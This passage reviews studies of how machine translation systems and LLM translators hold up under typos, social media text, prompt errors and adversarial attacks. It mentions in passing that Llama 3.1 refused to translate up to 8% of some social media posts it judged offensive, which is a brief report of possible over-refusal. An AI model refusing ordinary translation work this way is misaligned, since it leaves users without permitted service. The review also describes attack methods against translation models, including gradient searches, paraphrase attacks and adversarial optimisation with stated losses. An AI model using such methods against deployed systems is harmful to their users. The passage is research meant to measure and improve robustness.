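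TransFool can attack a closed system with fewer queries. It takes its gradients from Marian and queries the closed system only to decide when to stop. Against mBART50, a multilingual translator, it succeeded on 70% of English–French sentences with 27 queries each, while WSLS succeeded on 56% with 1,423. Sentences built on an English–German model also worked against English–French systems, and vice versa, with success rates between 61% and 66%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that their attack finds failures common to different systems. Another possible explanation is that the attack changes facts in the source sentence. Replacing Oregon with Quebec, for example, lowers the score against the old reference for every system and every target language, even if all of the translations are perfect.

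### Which positions matter most

An attacker who can change only a few words must choose where in the sentence to change them. In *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, Zeng and Xiong (2021) divided English sentences into ten zones and attacked words in one zone at a time. For both English–Chinese and English–Japanese translation, BLEU was lowest when the altered words were at the start of the sentence and rose the closer they were to the end.

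Their explanation is that the decoder uses its own earlier output to choose each new word, so a mistake in the first few words can cause errors in the rest of the translation. Changing the first source words can cause such early mistakes because, in these two language pairs, those words have the most influence on the first output word. Zeng and Xiong confirmed this by summing the model's attention weights, the α values that link each output word to the source words. The pattern might be weaker for a language pair in which the start of the source corresponds to the end of the translation.

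They turned the finding into an attack that picks positions according to their attention weight for the first output word. They compared it with picking positions at random and picking those with the largest gradients. In all three cases, a language model proposed similar words and the gradients selected one, so only the choice of position differed. Attention gave the lowest English–Chinese BLEU, 17.4, but random positions were less than 2 points behind at 19.2. Picking positions by gradient gave 22.2, so it was less effective than picking them at random, although gradients are useful for choosing the replacement word.

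They also tested whether errors in the decoder's input matter as much as errors in the source. During validation the decoder reads the preceding words of the reference translation, so they could alter those words directly. In English–Chinese translation, accuracy in predicting the next word was 71% with clean text, 61% with altered target words, 56% with altered source words and 47% with both.

### Changing one word and checking the rest

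Synonyms are hard to find automatically, but words that fit the same place in a sentence are easy to find. If "boys" replaces "girls", only the translation of that word should change. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking whether two outputs are related as expected when the correct output is unknown.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation*, apply the idea in a tool called TransRepair. In one of their examples, from July 2019, Google Translate translated "Men do good research in computer science" into a Chinese sentence meaning that men do "very good" research. When "Women" replaced "Men", the translation meant that women do "a lot" of research. Each translation makes sense on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

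TransRepair gets its word pairs from two sets of word vectors and accepts a pair only if the cosine similarity is above 0.9 in both, which yields 131,933 pairs. It replaces one noun, adjective or number at a time to make a mutant (an altered version of the sentence). It then uses a parser to discard mutants in which the new word plays a different grammatical role. TransRepair made 21,960 mutants from 2,001 news sentences, and 4,692 passed this filter. Sun and colleagues checked 400 of those by hand and found three bad ones, including one that changed "a kind spirit" to "a sort spirit".

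The next step is to compare the two translations while ignoring the word that was meant to change. The tool doesn't know which output word that is, so it does the following:

1. Mark the stretches in which the two translations differ.
2. Make shortened versions of each translation by deleting one differing stretch of up to five words at a time.
3. Compare every version of one translation with every version of the other, and keep the highest similarity as the consistency score.

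Suppose the doctor sentence, "The doctor arrived late", is translated into German as "Der Arzt kam zu spät", and "The nurse arrived late" as "Die Krankenschwester kam zu spät". Deleting "Der Arzt" and "Die Krankenschwester" leaves "kam zu spät" in both, for a perfect score of 1. If the second translation has a stray word, as in "Die Krankenschwester kam gestern zu spät" ("came too late yesterday"), the best match is "kam zu spät" against "kam gestern zu spät". These share three of four words, so the score is 0.75.

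The method misses some errors next to the replaced word. If the system writes "Die Krankenschwester ging zu spät" ("left too late"), the wrong verb is in the same differing stretch as "Krankenschwester". Deleting that stretch also deletes the error, so the score is 1 again.

Sun and colleagues tried four similarity measures, including BLEU and the length of the longest shared sequence. They set a threshold for each using 100 hand-labelled translations. With the shared-sequence measure, a score below 0.963 counts as a bug. On English–Chinese, the four measures flagged 36% to 41% of Google Translate's results and 40% to 46% of those from a transformer they trained themselves. They also inspected 298 results by hand and found inconsistencies in 36% for Google and 47% for the transformer. For Google, about one flagged case in five was a false alarm, usually because the two translations expressed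 the same thing in different words.

These rates are high partly because even a change of tone or a different spelling of a name counts as a bug. An inconsistency doesn't prove that either translation is wrong. The rates are also not attack success rates, since nobody searched for the most damaging replacement.

The same mutants can repair a translation. TransRepair translates up to 16 of them and ranks the results by the model's probabilities if they are available, and otherwise by similarity to all the other translations. It then puts the translation of the original word back into the top-ranked one. This fixed 28% of Google's flagged bugs without any access to the model. For the transformer, it fixed 30% with probabilities and about 20% without them. When Sun and colleagues inspected a sample of the changed translations, 87% of the pairs had become more consistent, but only 27% of the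 translations had become better and 8% had become worse.

### Deleting one character or one word

Deletion also has a predictable effect, because the translation should lose at most what the source lost. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a Chinese headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem loses one of the two characters in the word for "bombing". The remaining character still means "bombing", but the translation becomes "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

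In *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) measured how often deleting a single character or word causes a severe translation error. They trained character-based transformers on United Nations documents, translated 2,000 test sentences in each direction, and kept those whose translations scored above 0.5 BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. They then deleted each character of these sentences, one at a time, and later each word. They read every translation whose score fell below 0.1 and assigned it to one of four error types.

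| Type | Source after deletion | Meaning of the Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|
| Word changing | Occupational heath and occupational risks | Occupational ethics and occupational dangers |
| Inability | Christian PeaceAction Groups | "Christian Peaction Groups", left in English |
| Missing parts | esidential institutions: services for children | Services for children |
| Irrelevant | aternal breastfeeding | Raising funds for UN peacekeeping |

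The researchers count the last three types as severe. In the first experiment, 96 deletions lowered the BLEU score below 0.1, but only 18 of them caused severe errors. In the other 78, the system mistranslated only the damaged word. A low BLEU score is therefore useful for finding possible severe errors but not enough to confirm them. The table gives severe errors as a share of all deletions.

| Model | One character deleted | One word deleted |
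|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, 1 million training pairs | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| English–Chinese, 10 million | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| Chinese–English, 1 million | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Chinese–English, 10 million | 0.007% | 0.11% |

Each figure is based on 1 to 33 errors, so the small differences mean little. Deleting a word was severe more often than deleting a character, even though deleting a character creates misspellings that the model has never seen. Chinese sources were more robust than English ones, which surprised the researchers because a Chinese character carries more information than an English letter.

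More training data did not reduce every type of error. "Inability" errors rose from 10 to 33 with ten times as much English–Chinese data. Shi and colleagues trace them to names that human translators had left in English on the Chinese side, from which the model learned to copy. When they removed sentences with such names from the smaller training set, the copying errors disappeared.

A severe-error rate of 0.12% is negligible for random typos, but an attacker can try every deletion. The first model had 351 sentences above the threshold, with about 42 possible deletions each. If the 18 severe errors all fell in different sentences, 5% of the sentences had at least one deletion that caused a severe error, about 40 times the rate for a random deletion. The UN sentences that passed the threshold were also short, with about seven words each on the English side, so a lost letter damaged more of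 the sentence than it would in ordinary prose.

### Scoring the translation against the altered text

A tester can also discard the old reference and, like Zogaj and colleagues, score each translation against its own source. The altered sentence may then mean anything at all. Kalikman and colleagues do this in Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), the method that turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into one about an insult at the market. It lowers a sum of three scores:

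L = D + 20 · L_grammar + 50 · L_cohesion

D is the translation quality that the Sentinel model predicts from the source alone. L_grammar is high when a classifier considers the sentence ungrammatical, and L_cohesion is high when the sentence drifts away from the other candidates. All three have gradients. Each round of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradients for each of about 50 candidate texts and list the 200 replacements that promise the largest drop in L.
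2. Sample 64 single-token replacements per text, favouring positions with large gradients, and compute the true L of each result.
3. Keep the best texts, plus 15 random ones so that the candidates don't all become alike.

One version, ATO-Direct, can only swap whole English words, from a list of about 10,000, and typically changes one to three words. The other version, ATO-TwoPhase, also uses pieces of words. Its first phase turned the Iraq sentence into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase drops the difficulty score and makes the text more predictable to a large language model over 40 rounds. The final text was still harder to translate than the original.

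The researchers compared ATO with a paraphrasing model and with a "zero-shot baseline", an LLM told to replace two words to make the text harder to translate. The automatic scores are averages over 200 texts, five languages and three translation systems. People rated 25 texts and their translations by NLLB, the weakest of the three systems, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Text | xCOMET | Translation quality (human) | Grammar (human) | Plausibility (human) |
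|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Zero-shot | 0.86 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| ATO-Direct | 0.86 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

ATO-TwoPhase is clearly the hardest set on xCOMET, while ATO-Direct only ties with the LLM prompt. The human evidence is weaker, because ratings of translation quality fell by at most 0.4 and each average has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the intervals overlap. Ratings did not fall for the paraphrases, although xCOMET fell by 0.05.

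The altered texts read less naturally. The ATO-TwoPhase texts were as fluent as the originals by the language model's measure of predictability, but people rated their grammar 2.4 instead of 4.0. Some of the "errors" are therefore hard to judge. One altered text thanks a customer with the words "it was my cable to assist you today", which NLLB's Czech version renders with the word for a telegram, and it's not obvious what a good translation would have been. Other cases are clear failures, as when NLLB left out a whole sentence that it had translated correctly in the original text.

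These texts are not adversarial examples by Michel and colleagues' criterion, because they don't keep the meaning of the originals. A lower score may mean only that the new sentence is harder to translate than the original. But difficult test sentences are useful when the strongest systems all score near the top on ordinary test sets, and ATO's texts weren't difficult only for weak systems. ATO-TwoPhase lowered xCOMET by 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma.

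### Attacks without the reference or the model

Most attackers in these studies had two advantages that real attackers would lack. They used the reference translation both to choose the edits and to measure the damage, and they could query the target system without limit. TransFool has both advantages when it attacks a model directly. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022) removed these advantages in turn in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*.

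Merkhofer and colleagues' attack draws on 2.3 million pairs of paraphrases from a public database, which a program combines into as many as 1,000 rewordings of a sentence. The attacker translates them all and picks the one that best combines a small change in the source with a large change in the translation. The change in the translation is measured against the system's own translation of the clean sentence, so the attack needs no human reference. They tested it on eight systems that translate from English into German, Czech or Chinese, using 1,418 news sentences.

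The researchers count an attack as successful if Michel and colleagues' score S is above 1, meaning that the translation lost more similarity than the source. But S adds similarities from two languages, and chrF has a different scale in each. One pair of English sentences about an Afghan election has a chrF of 0.61, while their Chinese translations have a chrF of 0.13. An attack on a Chinese system could therefore appear to succeed just because Chinese scores fall faster. To correct for this, they converted each score into the English score that is equally rare among random pairs of text. The table counts successes after this correction.

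| What the attacker used to choose the edits | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system under attack | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| One other system | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |
| The seven other systems together | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Direct attacks still work when evaluated without the reference. Their S values fell from 1.10–1.27 to 1.04–1.20, but about two thirds of the sentences still lost more in translation than in the source. Some of these failures are serious. Changing "a recently detected mine" to "most recently detected mine" made one German system omit the mine, so that in its translation Prince Harry himself "last detonated in Angola".

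Without references and with the correction for scale, transfer from a single system almost disappears, with only two successes. With references and before the correction, the count was 31 of 56, but nearly half of those successes came from the mismatch between languages. Using seven systems at once helps, but the four successes without a reference are marginal, with S no higher than 1.02.

These results seem to contradict the large losses that Zhang and colleagues measured on Baidu and Bing, but WSLS replaced a fifth of the words, whereas the rewordings that Merkhofer and colleagues chose without a reference kept a chrF of about 93 with the original. Heavier edits probably transfer better, in part because they damage the source more. Neither study ran the other's test, so nobody knows how many of the failures on Baidu and Bing would remain after subtracting that damage.

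## How well recent translation systems withstand noise and attacks

Most early experiments with typos and attacks used translation systems trained from scratch for a single language pair. Developers now usually start from a much larger pretrained model, so the old results may no longer apply. To check this, Peters and Martins gave the same misspelled text to one older kind of system and three newer ones, and the newer systems lost far less quality. The most robust of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, is now several generations behind current models.

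### Four systems and four kinds of typo

Peters and Martins translated the FLORES-200 test set between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions. They put one typo into each of a chosen share of the source words, from 10% to 100%. The typos were swapping neighbouring letters, doubling a letter, dropping a letter or hitting a neighbouring key. They used each language's keyboard layout, such as AZERTY for French, to find neighbouring keys. Korean groups its letters into syllable blocks, so they split the blocks into single keystrokes before adding typos.

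These are the four systems:

- OPUS is a family of open translators, each trained from scratch on one language pair. They have 74 to 235 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.
- NLLB, Meta's multilingual translator, covers 202 languages. The version tested has 3.3 billion parameters.
- Tower is an LLM with 7 billion parameters, built from Meta's Llama 2 and tuned to follow translation instructions in 10 languages.
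- GPT-3.5 is a closed model whose size and training data OpenAI has not published.

To sum up a whole series of noise levels in one number, Peters and Martins introduced the COMET-slope. Let d(p) be the change in COMET, compared with clean text, when a share p of the words has a typo. They fit a straight line through zero, d(p) ≈ s·p, and the slope s that fits best is

s = Σ p·d(p) / Σ p²

where the sums run over the noise levels. The slope is the number of COMET points that the line predicts a system would lose if every word had a typo, so a value closer to zero is better. Multiplying it by 0.1 gives the predicted loss when one word in ten has a typo. These are the results for swapped letters in English–German translation.

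| System | COMET on clean text | COMET-slope | Predicted loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | −73.61 | 7.4 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | −22.45 | 2.2 |
| Tower | 88.21 | −19.42 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | 0.4 |

OPUS and GPT-3.5 score within four points of each other on clean text, but OPUS loses 19 times as much as GPT-3.5 when letters are swapped. If about 6% of the words people type on a keyboard contain an error, then at the same rates OPUS would lose 4.4 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 0.2.

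These predictions for light noise depend mostly on results for heavily damaged text. The formula averages the loss per damaged word across noise levels, weighting each level by p². If the levels are ten percentage points apart, the four highest determine about three quarters of the slope and the 10% level determines 0.3% of it. A system whose score falls quickly at first and then levels off would lose more at 10% than its slope suggests. Karpukhin and colleagues found that BLEU fell almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, up to about 40%, which gives some support for fitting a straight line.

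The table below gives the slopes for the other three typos in English–German, and for swaps in Korean–English, where the pattern is different.

| Test | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, doubled letter | −56.35 | −3.73 | −3.21 | −1.14 |
| English–German, dropped letter | −69.40 | −22.13 | −18.42 | −6.59 |
| English–German, neighbouring key | −74.13 | −26.20 | −28.64 | −8.19 |
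| Korean–English, swapped letters | −50.02 | −22.89 | −26.16 | −20.89 |

OPUS had the worst slope in all 32 combinations of typo and language pair, and GPT-3.5 had the best in 31. Doubled letters hardly affected the newer systems, presumably because the word keeps all of its letters in the right order. GPT-3.5 was less robust with Korean sources, where it lost about as much from swaps as NLLB did.

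Noise can make a translation worse without making it less fluent. Peters and Martins measured the fluency of the English output by how predictable it was to GPT-2, an older language model. With French sources, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent English as the noise increased. GPT-3.5's quality scores fell only slightly, but NLLB's fell considerably, with a slope of −20.75 for French–English swaps. A reader who doesn't know French would have no warning that NLLB's translations had become worse.

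### What might explain the difference

OPUS models are at least 14 times smaller than the other systems and the only ones that handle a single language pair. Either size or multilingual training could explain the gap in robustness. Peters and Martins tested both ideas by repeating the English–French swap experiment with two smaller versions of NLLB (1.3 billion and 600 million parameters) and with M2M, an earlier multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters.

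The 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the 3.3-billion one. M2M is also multilingual and almost the same size as the 1.3-billion NLLB, but it lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, so neither size nor multilinguality is enough to make a model robust. The 600-million NLLB fell between the larger NLLB models and the other two systems. Its smaller size could explain this, but its training also differed, because its developers trained it to imitate a much larger model.

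The tokenizer is another possible explanation, since a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces. Peters and Martins measured the average number of subwords per English word, with and without neighbouring-key typos. The last column gives the slope for the same typo in English–French.

| System | Pieces per word, clean | Pieces per word, with typos | COMET-slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | −73.35 |
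| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | −8.17 |

The OPUS tokenizer broke up misspelled words the most, which fits its poor results. But NLLB lost three times as much translation quality as GPT-3.5, even though the two ended up with nearly the same number of pieces per word.

Tower and GPT-3.5 split even correctly spelled Korean into very small tokens, so a typo changes less of the token sequence. When every word contained a character swap, the clean and noisy token sequences overlapped by 50% for Tower and 28% for NLLB (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall). Tower's translation quality still fell slightly more than NLLB's on Korean–English swaps. Peters and Martins note that this higher overlap does not appear in the other languages.

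Training data may matter more than any of this. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs cope better with realistic typos than with arbitrary ones because they were trained on a great deal of unedited text, which contains many misspellings in contexts that explain them. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for why NLLB is so much more robust than M2M, since both were trained on translated sentence pairs. None of the open models that Peters and Martins tested used any technique designed to make it tolerant of noise. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-3.5 did, so Peters and Martins warn against drawing scientific conclusions from its results.

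### Social media text

Typos made by a program are easy to control, but people who post online also use slang, abbreviations and emoji. MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments used in several earlier robustness studies, contains all of these. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), the report on a competition that used MTNT as its test set, lists examples such as *recieve*, "a tons of", *wanna*, *tbh* and "This is so kawaii", which puts a Japanese word into an English sentence. Michel and Neubig, who created the collection for *MTNT* (2018), estimated that only 2.18% of the words in its English-to-French source text are misspelled. The table compares English–French COMET scores on FLORES and on MTNT. The last column gives scores for models that Peters and Martins trained further on MTNT's training set.

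| System | FLORES, clean | MTNT | MTNT after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | 77.51 | 79.37 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | 79.20 | 80.85 |
| Tower | 88.79 | 80.65 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | 81.33 | – |

GPT-3.5 leads OPUS by 1.1 points on FLORES and by 3.8 on MTNT. Misspellings probably account for only part of the extra 2.7 points. Judging by the slopes for swaps, misspelling 2.18% of words would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.1, widening the gap by 1.4. The rest presumably comes from slang, unfamiliar topics and the style of the comments. All four systems scored 7 to 10 points lower on MTNT than on FLORES, but the texts differ and MTNT has no cleaned version, so it is unclear how much of that drop is due to noise.

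For a cleaner comparison, Peters and Martins turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that people have manually rewritten in standard spelling. They used 1,967 English posts, 583 German and 531 Spanish, in which 7% to 9% of the words needed changing. The posts have no reference translations, so they used a measure that does without them. Let x_c be the cleaned post and x_n the original, and let y_c and y_n be the system's translations of the two. Then

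ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

where QE is the score that COMETKiwi, a learned metric, predicts from a source and a translation alone. Both translations face the same cleaned source. A value near zero means that the noise did not hurt.

| System | English–German | German–English | English–Spanish | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 6.54 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 2.80 |
| NLLB | 2.73 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
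| Tower | 1.74 | 2.18 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The systems rank in the same order as before, but the gaps between them are smaller. In English–German, GPT-3.5 lost 5% as much quality as OPUS when letters were swapped and 18% as much on the social media posts, compared with 33% in Spanish–English. Translating abbreviations and slang probably requires knowing what people mean by them, and a system can tolerate jumbled letters without knowing that.

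The same experiment shows why consistency can't always replace quality as a measure of robustness. Peters and Martins also computed the BLEU overlap between y_n and y_c, which is higher when the two translations share more of their wording. In German–English, OPUS was slightly more consistent than Tower (75.4 against 74.6), although its quality fell almost twice as much. Niu and colleagues had found that consistency and quality measures nearly always ranked models alike, but their models shared an architecture.

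ΔQE has its own bias, because metrics of this kind prefer standard language. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *When the Gold Standard Isn’t Necessarily Standard*, compared the rules that human translators followed for four collections of French and English social media text. All four sets of rules required translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differed on most other informal features, such as stretched words, capital letters, abbreviations and hashtags. The translators of one collection turned the French *ouiii* into "yesss" and *mdr* into "lol", while those of another replaced stretched words with ordinary ones. When LLMs followed the rules that preserve informal style, their COMETKiwi scores often fell, even where the output was closer to the human reference. A system that standardizes every post can therefore get a misleadingly good ΔQE, and Nishimwe and colleagues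 cite several studies in which LLMs standardize text by default.

Changing the instructions in the prompt can change scores by more than the gap between old and new systems. On a set of French tweets, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8 on COMET without special instructions and 86.6 with the collection's own translation rules in the prompt. One reason is that many tweets begin with a list of usernames, which the references keep but LLMs tended to leave out. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to translate up to 8% of the posts in some collections, which it classified as offensive. Both problems lower the average scores that people read as robustness, though neither has much to do with understanding noisy text.

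Human judges mostly supported the effect of the instructions, though on a sample of only 50 posts from the most informal collection. They preferred the translation made with instructions for 38% of the posts and the one made without them for 12%, and called the rest ties. The instructions did not help with words that a model could not already translate. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives an example of this difficulty, in which a model translates a formal Chinese sentence into Japanese properly but loses the slang and tone when the same message is written in social media style.

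### Correcting the source first

One way to reduce the harm from typos is to correct them before translating. This can also be done with closed systems, since it doesn't change the model. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English text. JamSpell, a conventional spelling checker, looks at sequences of three words and processes more than 10,000 words a second on a laptop. The other, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model mT5 that they trained to correct errors, is much slower and sometimes invents text.

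When every word had characters swapped, the damaged sentences had a chrF of 40.0 against the originals. Correction raised it to 75.5 with JamSpell and 85.8 with mT5. For the English–French OPUS model, correction with mT5 added more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words had typos. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. Correction did little harm on clean text, where mT5 lowered the score by at most 0.11 points and JamSpell by at most half a point.

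These figures give a rough estimate of when correction is worthwhile. On clean English–German text, JamSpell lowers OPUS's score by 0.44 points, the same loss as when 0.6% of the words have swapped letters. It lowers GPT-3.5's score by 0.30 points, the same loss as swaps in about 8% of the words. On text with fewer swaps than that, GPT-3.5 would do worse with JamSpell even if every swap were corrected.

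Correction hurt every system, including OPUS, on Reddit comments. The last column gives the score when someone picks the best of the three translations for each sentence.

| System | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.51 | 76.42 | 76.41 | 78.65 |
| NLLB | 79.20 | 78.09 | 77.88 | 80.11 |
| Tower | 80.65 | 79.17 | 79.34 | 81.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.33 | 79.68 | 80.16 | 82.16 |

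The correctors were trained on other kinds of text and probably changed names and slang that were already correct. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29% of the sentences and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%. The last column is an upper limit, because picking the best translation requires the reference translation. Even that limit was below what OPUS and NLLB reached after further training on Reddit data.

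### Studies that still find damage

Zhao and colleagues appear to contradict Peters and Martins. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that typos consistently degrade the performance of LLMs. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using typos from their keyboard-based generator MulTypo. One of the five tasks was translating FLORES sentences between English and eleven other languages. Each prompt contained three example translations, whose source sentences also had typos.

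The detailed translation scores cover one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and are averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The naive generator ignores the keyboard layout, and WikiTypo contains errors from Wikipedia's edit history.

| Typo rate | MulTypo | Naive generator | WikiTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.35 | 35.47 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 31.39 | 30.16 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 29.68 | 24.21 | 22.47 |

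Zhao and colleagues do not report the translation metric or this model's score on clean text, so the loss at a 10% typo rate must be estimated. Extrapolating each column linearly from the scores at 40% and 10% to zero typos gives a clean score of 36.7, 37.2 or 37.6. A typo in one word in ten would then lower the score by about 4% to 6%, or more if the first typos do the most harm. At that rate, the choice of typo generator makes no difference. At 70%, the gap between the generators is larger than the loss from MulTypo's typos.

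The disagreement with Peters and Martins is largely about what each study compares. Peters and Martins find that new systems lose much less than old ones, while Zhao and colleagues find that each model loses something on noisy text compared with clean text, and these findings can both be true. Tower is an LLM of similar size to those Zhao and colleagues tested. Based on its English–German slope, it would lose about 2% at a 10% typo rate and 15% at 70%. Peters and Martins would call that robust because OPUS loses several times more. Zhao and colleagues included no older translator, so they can't tell whether robustness has improved. The percentages aren't comparable across the studies because one uses COMET and the other uses an unnamed metric with a different scale.

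The studies agree more about the role of model size than they appear to. Averaged over all five tasks, the relative loss from 10% typos fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest. For Qwen it was 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest, which shows no trend. Size seems to help within some families but doesn't guarantee robustness, as the comparison of NLLB and M2M also suggests.

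Robustness appears to vary with translation direction, but not in the same way for every system. Zhao and colleagues found that all three families coped better with typos when translating from English than into it, especially when the other language was Armenian or Georgian, which have their own scripts and less training data. The LLMs in Peters and Martins' swap test show the same pattern. Tower, for example, has a slope of −19.42 from English to German and −28.54 from German to English. NLLB shows the reverse, with slopes of −22.45 and −18.20. A plausible reason is that LLMs handle English better than any other language and so can more easily interpret a misspelled English word, while developers built NLLB to treat many languages more evenly. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, which weakens both findings.

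Adding example translations to the prompt improved scores for Gemma and Qwen up to three examples but did not reduce the loss from typos. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that three examples cut the loss from damaged instructions by about half. Example translations show the model what task to do, but they can't restore a word that a typo has destroyed.

### Errors in the instructions

People who translate with an LLM also mistype their prompts. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?* with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They translated 500 clean source segments for each of three language pairs, Czech–Ukrainian, German–English and English–Chinese. They took four prompts that competitors had used at WMT in 2024 and added seven kinds of error, such as misspellings by learners ("Tranzlate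 dhiss from"), phonetic spellings, simplified phrases and casual requests ("German version of this pls").

They then correlated translation quality with the similarity between the damaged prompt and the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality fell steadily as similarity fell.

| Error in the prompt | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| Random letters | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.75 |
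| Casual wording plus misspellings | 0.65 |
| Learners' misspellings | 0.49 |
| Simplified phrases plus misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrases | 0.18 |

Spelling mattered more than grammar or tone. But the correlation of 0.77 measures only how regularly quality fell, so the loss itself could have been small. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors, and that a good prompt with a few mistakes could beat a poor prompt without any. The best prompt for one model was sometimes the worst for another.

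Reading the lowest-scoring outputs showed that the translation itself had often stayed about the same. The models had added a sentence such as "here is your translation", repeated the source, or answered in the wrong language, and the metrics penalised the extra text. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose lower scores more often reflected a worse translation. COMET can also miss a serious failure such as output in the wrong language, because it may give a Russian translation a high score when the user asked for Ukrainian.

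One stress test replaced so many letters at random that people could hardly read the translation request, but left the language names and the source text intact. The models sometimes asked for clarification but frequently translated anyway, often after copying the garbled request or trying to decode it.

### Attacks on pretrained translators

None of these tests used errors chosen for their effect on the translation. Burnyshev and colleagues attacked two pretrained translators, the English–Russian version of Marian and the multilingual model mBART-50. Their main white-box attack replaces whole tokens one at a time and uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues did for letters.

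To keep the sentence close to the original, the attacker may change each position only once, must choose a new token whose vector is similar to the old one's, and may not change punctuation or very common words. A second attack, BLEUER, uses extra layers trained to predict BLEU. The third makes random edits, such as swapping letters.

Burnyshev and colleagues scored each attack by how much more similarity the translation lost than the source did. These are the gaps for each attack's best setting.

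| Similarity measure | BLEUER | Gradient | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| METEOR | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase similarity | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The random edits outperformed the gradient attack on all three measures. This does not show that searching for edits is useless, because the gradient attack could only exchange whole tokens under strict rules, while the random one could break words into fragments the models had rarely seen. The kind of edit mattered more than how the attack chose it. Burnyshev and colleagues also tried choosing letter edits with gradients. Together with random letter swaps, this gave the best balance between a small change in the source and a large change in the translation.

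Some examples support the conclusion that the models mostly translated the damaged sentences faithfully. The token attack turned "gallon" into "ormoneon", and the Russian translation referred to a hormone. BLEUER split the word into "gall on", and the system still produced the Russian word for gallon.

The BLEU figures fit that conclusion less well. When a system's own clean translation serves as the reference, Michel and colleagues' success score S equals 1 plus this gap. S would then be 1.20 for the random edits and 1.11 for the gradient attack, both above the threshold of 1 for a successful attack. The caveat from Merkhofer and colleagues applies, because BLEU may fall faster in Russian than in English for the same amount of damage. Paraphrase similarity, which compares vectors for whole sentences, avoids some of that problem and shows almost no gap.

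A vector comparison can also hide a failure. When random edits scrambled every word of the sentence about cars and gallons, the system copied the jumbled English into its output with small changes instead of translating it. If the metric scores both the scrambled source and the copied output as very different from the originals, the two changes cancel out and the gap is near zero. Marian and mBART-50 are also older models of moderate size, so the results apply more to the translators of the early 2020s than to LLMs.

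### Tests on current models

The newest models in these typo tests are open ones with up to 13 billion parameters, and the strongest closed one is GPT-3.5. Later closed models probably handle ordinary misspellings, such as swapped letters, at least as well as GPT-3.5, though the evidence is indirect. Peters and Martins cite work in which GPT-4 could correct some kinds of scrambled text, and a model that can restore a word can usually translate it. It is harder to predict how later models handle Korean typos, which GPT-3.5 handled much less well.

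For *RoCS-MT* (2023), Bawden and Sagot selected English Reddit comments for their unusual spelling, abbreviations and missing vowels, normalised them by hand, and had professionals translate them into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. Testers can therefore translate both versions of a comment and score them against the same reference. Peters and Martins later wrote that, to their knowledge, no collection combined noisy sentences, cleaned versions of the same sentences and reference translations, but RoCS-MT comes close to that. The translators worked from the normalised text, as Nishimwe and colleagues explain, so the references favour systems that write standard language. On the English–French part, without special instructions, four of the six LLMs that Nishimwe and colleagues tested scored higher than NLLB and two scored lower. IBM's Granite 4.1, from 2026, scored 74.3, compared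 with 73.2 for NLLB and 76.4 for the older Gemma 2.

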